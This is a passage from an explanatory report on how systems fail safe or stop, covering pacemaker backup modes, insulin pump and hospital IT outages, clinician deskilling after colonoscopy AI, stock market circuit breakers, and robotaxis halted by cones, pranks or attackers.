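The first notices about this family of pacemakers, called Accolade, reported two deaths. *Pacemaker Recall*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also reported 832 injuries. The latest count, in the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, is four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries as of March 18, 2026.

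Many of the 2,557 injuries are probably operations to replace a device early, which the 2025 safety notice describes as the most common outcome. The notice reports only 1,360 switches to Safety Mode among about 1.8 million pacemakers distributed. But it also cites a study by Caughron and colleagues in which 52% of at-risk patients had a major complication after their pacemaker entered the mode. Safety Mode is therefore rare, and a nuisance for most patients who experience it, but very dangerous for the minority who depend on pacing.

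Other manufacturers' backup modes seem safer. *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) counted major events in FDA adverse event reports from 2014 to 2024, finding 537 in Safety Mode, 80 in Abbott's backup mode and 31 in Medtronic's. These totals don't show how risky each mode is, because nobody knows how many pacemakers entered it. The reported causes are better evidence of a difference. Reports described suppressed pacing or false sensing in 204 of the 354 fainting events in Safety Mode, but in none of the 71 in the other two modes.

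Boston Scientific had warned of the same problem in an older pacemaker family, Ingenio, in 2021. The Heart Rhythm Society passed on an occurrence rate of 8% at nine years and 49% at eleven. The company's first software fix for Accolade, in August 2025, did not disable the wireless link in every situation, and in some patients a nearby magnet caused it to disable the link unnecessarily. A second version followed in March 2026. An alert in the software may still be too sensitive, which could lead surgeons to remove pacemakers that would have worked safely for longer.

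Turning off the radio also has a drawback, because the clinic can no longer monitor the patient remotely. The monitoring system lists the patient as unmonitored after 14 days. This is still a much better fallback than Safety Mode, since a clinic can call a patient in for a check but cannot respond in time to a 20-second pause in their heartbeat.

### When an insulin pump loses its algorithm

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. Control-IQ, an algorithm from the pump company Tandem, adjusts delivery to current and predicted glucose and can give extra insulin, according to MD+DI's *Tandem’s Recalled Insulin Pump App Connected to 224 Injuries*. Users still have to enter their meals.

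What happens after a failure depends on which part has stopped. The table shows the usual arrangement, though products differ:

| What is lost | What the pump does | How long this is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings or the algorithm | Returns to a background rate set in advance, usually after a short gap | Days or longer, if the user tests their glucose and adjusts the doses |
| The phone app | Carries on | Indefinitely, if the app only displays data |
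| The pump | Delivers nothing | A few hours, unless the user injects insulin |

Every pump ran on preset rates before closed-loop systems existed, so the first fallback is well tested, but the preset rate can still be wrong at the moment of the switch. Suppose exercise has cut someone's insulin need to 0.4 units an hour, the algorithm has reduced delivery to match, and the sensor then fails. If the preset rate is 1 unit an hour, the pump delivers 1.8 units too many over three hours. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the excess eventually lowers it by 90 mg/dL, which would take someone from 130 to a dangerous 40. Eating something can prevent this, but a sleeping user needs a loud alarm to wake them first.

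A pump that stops causes the opposite problem, high glucose. Pumps contain only fast-acting insulin, which wears off within hours and leaves the body with no reserve. The blood can then also become dangerously acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis.

### The Tandem app recall

On February 12, 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of its iPhone app, which caused insulin pumps to shut down. An FDA bulletin explains that the app could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system relaunching it each time. The resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, so the pump shut down sooner than expected.

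By April 15 the FDA had received reports of 224 injuries, and the recall covered 85,863 devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. That is about one reported injury for every 380 devices. Some reports may describe high glucose that the user corrected without lasting harm.

Tandem issued a corrected version in March, but in August it acknowledged that some customers' batteries were still draining (Tandem Diabetes Care, 2024). It released another version on August 20. On October 9, when the problem had lasted nearly eight months, it told users to delete that version and install it again, according to the FDA recall record.

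The pump could run its algorithm without the phone, but the app's crashes still caused injuries because the phone kept relaunching the app, and the repeated Bluetooth connections drained the pump's battery. Relaunching a crashed app is sensible, but apparently nothing limited how often the phone could do it. A pump could preserve its remaining charge by blocking Bluetooth connections once its battery runs low, much as the updated pacemakers turn off their radio to keep pacing.

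### Hospitals after the CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world at once. Recovery was slow because staff had to repair each computer by hand. A hospital with 5,000 crashed computers and 50 people who can each repair four an hour would need 25 hours to repair them all.

Hospitals reported delayed and canceled procedures and diverted patients that day, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). Some hospitals were barely affected, while others had trouble partly because local emergency call centers were down.

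The best measurement of the disruption comes from Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They had already built a system to monitor hospitals from outside for ransomware attacks. It probed hospitals' internet addresses every three hours to count how many responded, and every two and a half hours it contacted the interfaces that other software uses to request patient records. The study covered hospitals that use record software from the company Epic, for two weeks on either side of the outage.

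Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a detectable disruption. The researchers examined 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The rest were irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify. About 58% of services recovered within six hours, but nearly 8% were down for more than two days.

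The 34% is only a rough estimate of the share of hospitals affected. The address scans flagged a hospital when its count moved at least two standard deviations from normal. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 50 hospitals would drop that low by chance in each round of scans. The scans would also miss a hospital whose bedside computers had crashed while its public servers kept running. The record interfaces give clearer evidence of a real outage, with 128 failures on July 19 compared with an average of six a day beforehand.

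The study does not show whether any patient was harmed. Tully and colleagues had no data on deaths, errors or delays in treatment, and an interface that does not respond to requests from outside a hospital may still work for the doctors inside it. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare treatment times and outcomes from that day for patients at affected hospitals and similar patients elsewhere. A short outage may also mainly harm a few patients, such as those having a stroke, and an average over all patients could easily hide that harm.

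### Detection rates before and after AI

When an AI tool stops, a clinician usually has to do the task alone, and may have become worse at it since the hospital installed the tool.

The best-known evidence for this is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four centers in Poland that used an AI tool to mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor examined the bowel. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, so a higher rate means fewer cancers later.

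They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced the tool. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may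 instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the AI to point things out.

Two other findings make skill loss alone a less convincing explanation for the drop. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the detection rate with AI in the later period was only 25.3%. That is lower than the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. The doctors also did 47% of the later procedures without AI, so they were still getting regular practice. AI may well have caused part of the drop, but probably less than the full 6 points.

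The researchers see "a genuine change in behavior" and note that it appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors. If the cause is reduced attention, the change could be quicker to reverse than a lost skill, perhaps by reminding doctors that the AI is off.

The review found no other study that measured this kind of skill loss directly. A better design compares doctors with and without AI during the same months, so that seasons and workload affect both groups. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) used this design at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), a prospective trial, tracked how often doctors with different levels of experience found polyps of at least 5 millimeters.

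### How much a stop costs when skills fade

If AI does erode skills, a stop costs more than the help the AI was giving. Let g be the number of percentage points that AI adds to the detection rate while it works, and l the number that unaided detection falls after doctors get used to it. Each procedure without AI is then g + l points worse than one with it. If u is the share of procedures done without AI, introducing the tool raises average detection when (1 − u)g is greater than ul, which is the same as

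u < g/(g + l).

Trials disagree about g. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis which found that AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 points. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports a German trial with ten very experienced doctors, which found a gain of only 1.6 points, from 32.9% to 34.5%, that was not statistically significant. If l is the full 6 points from Poland, AI is worth having if fewer than 57% of procedures go without it for the 8-point gain, or fewer than 21% for the 1.6-point gain.

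A tool that is down 1% of the time easily passes either test. Skill loss is therefore a weak argument against AI that nearly always works, but a much better one against installing it in only half the rooms. The kind of growth the AI finds also matters. In a 2026 randomized trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and detection of advanced ones was similar across groups. Junior doctors gained measurably from the AI, so they may also lose more when it stops, and some may never have learned to work without it.

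### Downtime procedures and drills

Hospitals' plans for working without computers are called downtime procedures. Staff write orders on paper, telephone urgent test results to the ward and use printed or read-only copies of medication lists. When the computers are working again, staff have to enter everything that happened in the meantime. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often underprepared for downtime and that earlier studies link it to more medical errors, but that broadly applicable data on patient outcomes are lacking.

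Clinical AI needs some additions to these plans. Staff have to know that the tool has stopped, which may not be obvious. For example, an AI may move scans with suspected brain bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. If it fails, the list goes back to order of arrival and looks normal. With 40 scans waiting and three minutes for each, a bleed in the middle of the list waits about an hour. The screen should show that the AI is off, and someone should pick out the urgent cases by hand. Once the AI is working again, staff can run it on the scans from the outage to catch anything they missed.

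The plan should also cover long outages. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a 2025 commentary on the CrowdStrike incident, puts the average downtime after a successful cyberattack at more than 24 days. Radiology staff can get through a six-hour outage by skipping breaks, but during a three-week outage the department needs more radiologists or fewer patients.

Drills can test whether staff notice the failure, find the paper forms and know whom to call. There is much less reason to think that an occasional day without AI preserves clinical skill. In Poland, detection fell even though the doctors worked without AI almost half the time. Practice on recorded videos with known answers might work better and would not withhold a useful tool from real patients.

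A single hospital would struggle to find out whether its drills work. To have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in its detection rate from 28% to 22%, it would need about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period it compares. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their results, including detection rates from unplanned outages, which would otherwise go unused.

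## Trading halts in financial markets

Stock exchanges sometimes stop trading on purpose, under rules they publish in advance. A circuit breaker halts trading across a whole market when prices move by a set amount, and similar rules pause trading in individual stocks. Investors cannot sell their shares during a halt, and fear of this can make them sell before one begins.

### What a halt is for

US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, the usual argument for them is that a halt gives brokers time to contact their clients and get new instructions or more cash. Many investors borrow to buy shares. Someone with $100 of shares and $75 of debt has a stake of $25, which a 7% fall reduces to $18. The broker may then make a margin call, a demand for more cash, and sell the shares if the cash doesn't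 arrive. Forced sales push prices down and lead to more margin calls. A halt gives borrowers time to pay and potential buyers time to check whether news caused the fall.

A halt also prevents people from selling when they have good reason to. When the bad news is real, the halt delays the move to the right price. This is one reason CFA Institute (2016), an association of investment professionals, argued for using circuit breakers only as a last resort.

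A trading halt can speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt, a problem called the magnet effect. If traders expect a halt, some sell early to avoid getting locked in, and their sales push prices toward the threshold that triggers it.

The first halt by the US circuit breaker, on October 27, 1997, may have encouraged further selling. The Dow reached the first threshold, a loss of 350 points, at 2:36pm. Trading resumed after half an hour, and 24 minutes later the index reached the second threshold, a loss of 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The first threshold was a fall of only 4.54%, a level the index had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of US exchanges and trading firms, describes these events and says that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the threat of an early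 close may all have contributed to the selling after the first halt.

### China, January 2016

China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, after its stock market fell steeply in 2015. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by early afternoon. Trading resumed after a 15-minute halt, but seven minutes later the index was down 7% and trading ended for the day. The market had traded for about two hours and 20 minutes instead of the usual four hours. On January 7, the session lasted 30 minutes including the halt, leaving only about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that day, its fourth in operation.

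Chance alone is a poor explanation for the speed of the second fall on January 4. Suppose the index moves randomly, with a standard deviation of 3% over a 240-minute trading day. Its standard deviation over t minutes is then

3% × √(t/240),

or 0.5% over seven minutes. A further drop of two percentage points is about four times that, which would happen in roughly one case in 10,000. But whatever caused the first fall may simply have continued, and any bad news had 15 minutes to build up during the halt.

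Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility. They had only two days to study, both during a panic, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of the panic. The rule still probably made January 7 worse, because anyone who had failed to sell on January 4 had learned that a 5% fall might leave only a few more minutes to sell.

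### A model of the magnet effect

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed theory of trading halts. The basic version, in a 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, has two groups of investors, one stock and a riskless bond. The stock pays out once, at the end of a period that can be thought of as a day. The groups disagree about how much it will pay, and bad news can make one of them more pessimistic. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock.

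Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the optimists' and pessimists' valuations of the stock, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists value it at 100, the pessimists value it at 90 and the optimists have 80% of the wealth, the price is about 98.

A circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the period if the price falls to a threshold. An optimist with borrowed money could not sell after that, however bad the news became, and might lose everything. Investors in the model will not risk losing everything, so the optimists pay off their loans by the time the market closes. They can then hold only as much stock as their own wealth can buy. The pessimists have to hold the rest, and they are willing to do so only once the price falls to 90. The closure itself lowers the price by about 8%.

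The optimists reduce their borrowing before the price reaches the threshold, as a closure becomes more likely. Bad news therefore lowers the price both because the stock will pay out less and because a closure is more likely. This makes the price more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. Surprisingly, the effect is stronger when the pessimists hold little of the wealth. If they had 80% of it in the example, the price would already be about 92 and would fall by only 2% at the closure.

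The model leaves out most of the reasons for having a circuit breaker, since nobody in it panics, makes a mistake or knows something that others don't. It therefore shows the drawbacks of a halt better than the benefits. Even so, the draft finds that a circuit breaker makes very large daily price ranges less likely. Once halted, the model's market stays closed until the end of the period, which is much more like China's 7% rule than a 15-minute halt. A 15-minute halt should have a weaker effect because investors are locked in only briefly.

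Chen and his co-authors tested the model on S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the main US share index, from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they found volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely, as the market got closer to a threshold. This fits the model, but markets tend to become more volatile as they fall even without a circuit breaker.

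*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) notes that earlier studies disagreed about the magnet effect. One found it in Korean shares, while another found that US Treasury bond futures tended to reverse direction near their limits.

### The four US halts of March 2020

Under current US rules, falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 each halt trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The index fell by 7% four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never reached the 13% threshold.

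| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30am | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, and it found no evidence of a magnet effect. It pointed out that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. This is a weak argument, because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. A better example it gave was March 11, when the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching the 7% threshold.

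Three of the halts are weak evidence for or against the magnet effect. They came within six minutes of the 9:30am opening, after overnight futures had already fallen as far as their rules allowed, so bad news had pushed prices down before anybody could try to get ahead of a halt. March 18 is a better test, because the market fell for about two hours before the halt. In the last few minutes of that fall, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January levels for most groups of securities, so buyers and sellers had not left the market, but prices were more volatile than usual.

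It is also hard to tell whether the halts calmed the market. Volatility fell after trading resumed, but it usually falls during the first hour of a normal day too. Hui Chen told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of dysfunction before the halts and that the market "probably would have been fine" without them, which would make these false stops.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased right after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The halts probably did little harm, but it is uncertain whether they helped.

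### Five seconds in May 2010

A much shorter pause may have helped end the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. The Dow fell about 9% between 2:32pm and 2:45pm. Market-wide halts required a 10% fall at the time, so share trading continued throughout. But at about 2:45pm, after a rapid 5% fall, the futures exchange CME automatically paused its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds, and the Dow rebounded within minutes.

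Automated traders can cancel and replace many orders in five seconds, although that is too short to phone a client or answer a margin call. The speed of the fall also triggered the pause, so there was no fixed price that traders could rush to sell ahead of. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but this is a single case, and the selling might have been about to end anyway.

About 14% of securities fell more than 10% from their 2:40pm prices, and some traded for one cent. Regulators responded by introducing trading pauses for individual securities.

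### August 24, 2015: many small halts

On August 24, 2015, many such pauses occurred as US shares fell sharply at the opening. Murray's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday* cites a Wall Street Journal report that more than 1,200 stocks and exchange-traded funds paused that day. Securities can pause more than once, so this figure may count pauses rather than distinct securities.

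An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share itself. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders profit from any gap. If the fund costs less than the basket, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. When many of those shares have stopped trading, traders can't sell them or be sure what they are worth.

Suppose halted shares make up 20% of a fund's value and might reopen 15% lower. The fund could then be worth 3% less than its last known value, so a cautious trader will buy only at a discount of at least 3%. If sellers push the fund's price down further, the fund can reach its own price limit and pause as well. Each pause might make sense for the security involved, but together they remove prices that traders need to value other securities.

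### South Korea in 2026

South Korea halted trading unusually often in 2026. Its circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8%. A milder rule called a "sidecar" suspends program trading (computers placing orders for many shares at once) for five minutes when KOSPI 200 futures are down at least 5% for a minute. A matching rule covers sharp rises. On November 6, the circuit breaker tripped three minutes after the opening. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

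Sidecars were much more common. The KOSPI had 43 by July 30, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). On November 23, there was one for the second session in a row.

Industry officials told Lee that prices had often kept falling after a sidecar until the circuit breaker tripped. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a market that falls 8% will almost always pass 5% on the way. Judging the sidecar would also require counting the days when the market fell more than 5% but stopped short of 8%.

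The record after full halts looks better, but the halts may not be the reason, because prices often bounce after a very large fall. The Financial News (2026) found that the KOSPI rose the next day after nine of 12 earlier circuit breakers, although that pattern had recently changed. *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker* (2026) reported that on March 9 the index's loss shrank from more than 8% to 6.5% by mid-afternoon.

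The number of halts mostly reflects how volatile the market was. If an index moves randomly with a daily standard deviation of σ, the chance that it falls g below the previous close at some point in the day is about

2Φ(−g/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a σ of 2%, an 8% fall happens on about one day in 16,000. With a σ of 4%, it happens on one day in 22. Chen recommends wider thresholds for more volatile markets. South Korea's threshold is wider than the American one, but it still looks narrow for a year like 2026.

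### Trading agents that stop themselves

A trading program can also have its own loss limit. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated markets with hundreds of AI trading agents built on language models. When each agent had to stop trading after losing 3% of a full position, the agents no longer made price shocks worse. The paper concludes that such a limit should stop an agent from trading rather than force it to sell, because many agents selling at once would deepen a fall in prices.

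It also tested a fast rule, outside the language model, that halts the agents when prices move unusually far. With the trigger at three standard deviations, 400 agents running on DeepSeek's model had 0.6 false halts in a calm hour, or about four in a 6.5-hour trading day. Raising the trigger to five standard deviations cut false halts by two-thirds but gave the agents less protection against a real crash. At three standard deviations, agents running on Google's Gemini halted 2.4 times an hour, because they bought when prices dipped and so moved the market more. The right threshold therefore depends partly on which model the agents use.

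### Spacing and length

China's thresholds were too close together. Suppose a market with a σ of 3% reaches its first threshold near the start of the day. By the formula above, it has about a 50% chance of falling another two percentage points before the close, even with no magnet effect. The chance of falling another six points, the gap between the first two American thresholds, is about 5%.

Thresholds can also be too wide to be useful, as they were in the 2010 flash crash. The first threshold on US exchanges was equivalent to a fall of about 12% in 1988 and 5.4% in early 1997. It was 10% from 1998 and has been 7% since the changes that followed the flash crash. In 2016, an advisory subcommittee cited China's experience in proposing a return to 10%, but the Working Group saw no need for that change after March 2020.

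The longer a halt lasts, the more risk investors face while they can't trade. If daily volatility (σ) is 3%, a typical price move over a 390-minute American trading day is 0.04% in five seconds, 0.6% in 15 minutes and 3% in the whole day. Closing for the day is about five times as risky for investors as a 15-minute halt, and gives them a much stronger reason to sell before trading stops. But a halt has to be long enough for its purpose. Automated traders may need only seconds to replace their orders, while a person who has to answer a margin call needs at least several minutes.

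A different trigger might also weaken the magnet effect. Chen suggests looking for direct signs of a disorderly market instead of relying on the price alone. This is hard to do. *Circuit breakers and market runs* distinguishes people who sell because they need cash now from people who sell only to get ahead of others. Halting the second group does no harm, but a regulator may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

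Simple price rules have problems too. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied halts in S&P 500 futures immediately after economic data releases and found that prices tended to overshoot the level the news justified. They see a trade-off in simple rules, which are easy to understand but keep the market from pricing real news at once. If traders can't predict a more complicated rule, they have no exact price to sell ahead of, but some may start selling at any sign of trouble.

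### Coordination between exchanges

If one exchange halts and another doesn't, sellers can move to the one that is still open. In March 2020, CME learned of each stock market halt on a conference call and stopped its futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades reported after the halts.

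The futures rules also differed from those for shares. Overnight futures could fall only 5%, so they hit their limit before three of the halts and stopped showing how much further share prices were likely to fall. CME has since widened that limit to 7%. It now also reopens its futures five minutes before shares resume trading, which gives investors a current price.

### Reopening auctions

Restarting a market has its own risks, as restarting a refinery does. If normal trading resumed directly, the first few sell orders might meet almost no buyers and send the price down again. Exchanges therefore hold a reopening auction, collecting orders during the halt and then setting a single price at which the most shares can trade.

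In March 2020, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each 15-minute halt, so none was closed for more than half an hour at a time. The Working Group found that opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January. The halts therefore did not drive traders away, although the auctions relied heavily on a few large firms.

Some exchanges also used collars, which limit how far the reopening price can be from a reference price. If the auction would produce a price outside the collar, the exchange extends the auction so more orders can arrive. Exchange-traded funds that reopened this way were less likely to pause again within the next half hour than funds that did not. Nasdaq had no such extensions in March 2020 but has since added them.

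Euronext, which runs several European exchanges, can sometimes avoid a halt. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) explains that when an order would push a share's price past its limit, the exchange may carry out only the part that fits within the limit and let trading continue. Otherwise it halts trading in the share and reopens it with an auction.

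## Stops triggered on purpose

People who know what makes a robotaxi stop can stop one on purpose, without hacking it or impersonating a police officer. A car programmed to be cautious around people will stop as readily for someone who wants to cause trouble as for a lost child. This goes further than anticipating a stop, as traders can do by selling before a circuit breaker trips.

### The cone protest of 2023

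In the summer of 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel stopped dozens of Cruise and Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The group wants fewer cars and better public transport. It timed a "Week of Cone" to a CPUC vote, then scheduled for July 13, on whether the two companies could expand. According to Vice's *‘Week of Cone’*, members got the idea after happening to see a driverless car standing still with a cone on its hood.

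A reporter for Mission Local (2023) joined the group one night and watched it stop three cars in about an hour and a half. On its busiest night that week, the group stopped about ten. The activists tried to choose empty cars and to avoid bus stops and the middle of junctions. Dark windows made it hard to see whether a car was empty, and a woman inside one Waymo car swore at them.

The activists suspected that the cone partly blocked the car's laser sensors, but Waymo said they misunderstood how its cars work. Neither company explained the effect to KQED for *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. A car with an unexplained object on its hood should not just drive off, so these were probably not false stops, even though they were triggered maliciously.

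Someone had to go to each car to release it. In the activists' experience, company crews could arrive within ten minutes. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reported that a technician had to reset the car, while KQED reported that the car would not move until someone removed the cone. If removing the cone is enough, remote staff could use the car's external speaker to ask a passer-by to remove it.

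Waymo called the protest vandalism and threatened to report it to the police. Cruise said the protest risked creating congestion but had no significant impact on service. The size of the fleets supports Cruise's claim about service. The companies had about 400 cars on the streets at night. If ten of them each stood still for 30 minutes during a 90-minute outing, the fleets lost 300 of 36,000 car-minutes, or less than 1%. This calculation doesn't include delays to the people stuck behind those ten cars. The city's transport agency refused to endorse the protest because stalled cars were already delaying buses and emergency crews.

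The protest was effective publicity, with one tweet getting about 4.6 million views, but the CPUC still approved the expansion in August.

### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

At dusk one day in July 2025, about 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco and ordered Waymos at the same time. Riley Walz, a software engineer, revealed the prank in October and called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attacks that overwhelm a website with requests. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes his account. Nobody got in, the cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. The company eventually disabled rides within two blocks until morning.

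The pranksters tied up as much as eight hours of car time for about $250 in fees. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* (Hong, 2026) treats the prank as a cybersecurity problem, but better network security would not have prevented it, because the pranksters ordered rides as any customer can, without breaking into any system.

Walz said the effect was probably much like the end of a big concert, which seems fair. Driverless cars also crowd into dead ends without a prank. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a San Francisco resident who put out cones and a sign to keep Waymo cars off one such street. Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025) reports that, after the prank became public, Waymo said it was always refining how it distributes cars at specific locations. But on July 4, 2026, more than 30 of its cars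 got stuck in one parking area.

### Passengers trapped by an attacker

The prank mostly inconvenienced Waymo, but other people have used the cars' caution to threaten passengers. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes an attack in San Francisco that January. A man punched the windows of a Waymo car, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill Doug Fulop and the two other passengers for giving money to a robot. Fulop called Waymo, which said that it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, and the car drove off once he moved away.

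On May 9, 2026, two men attacked a Waymo car carrying Sherman Watson. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), the car stayed still after one man grabbed its bumper, and remote staff declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed its windows. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass. Barmann (2026) adds in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn.

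Some passengers would still rather have a car that waits. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo car and demanded that its passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told a reporter that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

Waymo called the Fulop attack a "rare occurrence". Its policy of staying put is right in most situations, but it can fail badly in a violent attack. Suppose driving off slowly has a 1% chance of seriously injuring a person beside the car. That risk is too high if the only benefit is avoiding a short delay. But if the attacker has a 3% chance of seriously injuring the passenger, the expected harm from staying put is three times as high as from driving off. Remote staff would struggle to estimate either probability over a video link, and a mistake could kill someone. They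 could safely take simpler steps, such as sounding the horn, calling the police and moving the car as soon as there is a gap.

### Cars that stop for harmless objects

In the cases so far, the car had a good reason to be careful, but in *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for stops that had no such reason. They tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. A planner is the part of the driving software that decides when to cruise, stop or change lanes.

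A program needs a definition of "unnecessary" to find unnecessary stops. The researchers wrote rules describing objects that should not affect how the car drives, such as ones completely off the road. Their program, PlanFuzz, added such objects to simulated scenes and measured how close the planner came to changing its decision. PlanFuzz then kept adjusting the scenes in which the planner came closest. It started from 11,912 scenes covering eight kinds of driving situation.

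PlanFuzz found nine weaknesses, with at least one in every planner. Seven could make a car stop permanently, another could keep it from reaching its destination, and the last could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues thought one was probably a programming bug. They blamed the other eight on overly cautious planners, which left too much room around harmless objects or misjudged what nearby people and vehicles would do.

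These results are from 2022, and Wan told KQED that they were not specifically about Cruise or Waymo. Commercial robotaxis have remote staff who can correct a mistaken stop, but this doesn't always work. The paper describes a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones and contacted remote staff twice, which made things worse. A crew eventually had to come, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes.

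Excessive caution is harder to fix than a bug because a smaller safety margin may cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest varying the margin with speed, since a slow car needs less room. Developers can also run a tool like PlanFuzz before releasing their software. The tool needs access to the planner's code, which gives the developers of a private system an advantage over outsiders.

### Resisting stops or limiting their effect

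A company can make its cars harder to stop, or it can reduce the harm that each stop does.

Suppose people deliberately stop a fleet's cars 1,000 times a year, for ten minutes each, and every minute causes 1 unit of harm, for a total of 10,000 units. If the company makes its cars less willing to stop and half the attempts fail, it prevents 5,000 units of harm. But if a collision causes 1,000 units, five extra collisions a year would cancel out that benefit. Releasing the cars in five minutes instead of ten also prevents 5,000 units, and it causes no collisions as long as staff check that the way is clear. Making the cars less willing to stop would also reduce the number of ordinary false stops, but faster release would shorten all of them.

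The extra collisions would also mostly hurt people uninvolved in the attacks. One of the cone activists complained to Vice that driverless cars used to stop completely before a crosswalk with a pedestrian in it but had started to inch forward. Cars that ignored cones would be a problem for firefighters, who used a cone to keep a Cruise car from moving that same July.

| Measure | Benefit | Main drawback |
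|---|---|---|
| Making cars less willing to stop | Some attempts fail | More collisions, including on days when nobody attacks |
| Releasing cars faster | Each stop is shorter | Needs a person nearby if something has to come off the car |
| Moving clear before stopping | The car blocks less traffic | Unsafe with covered sensors or a person against the car |
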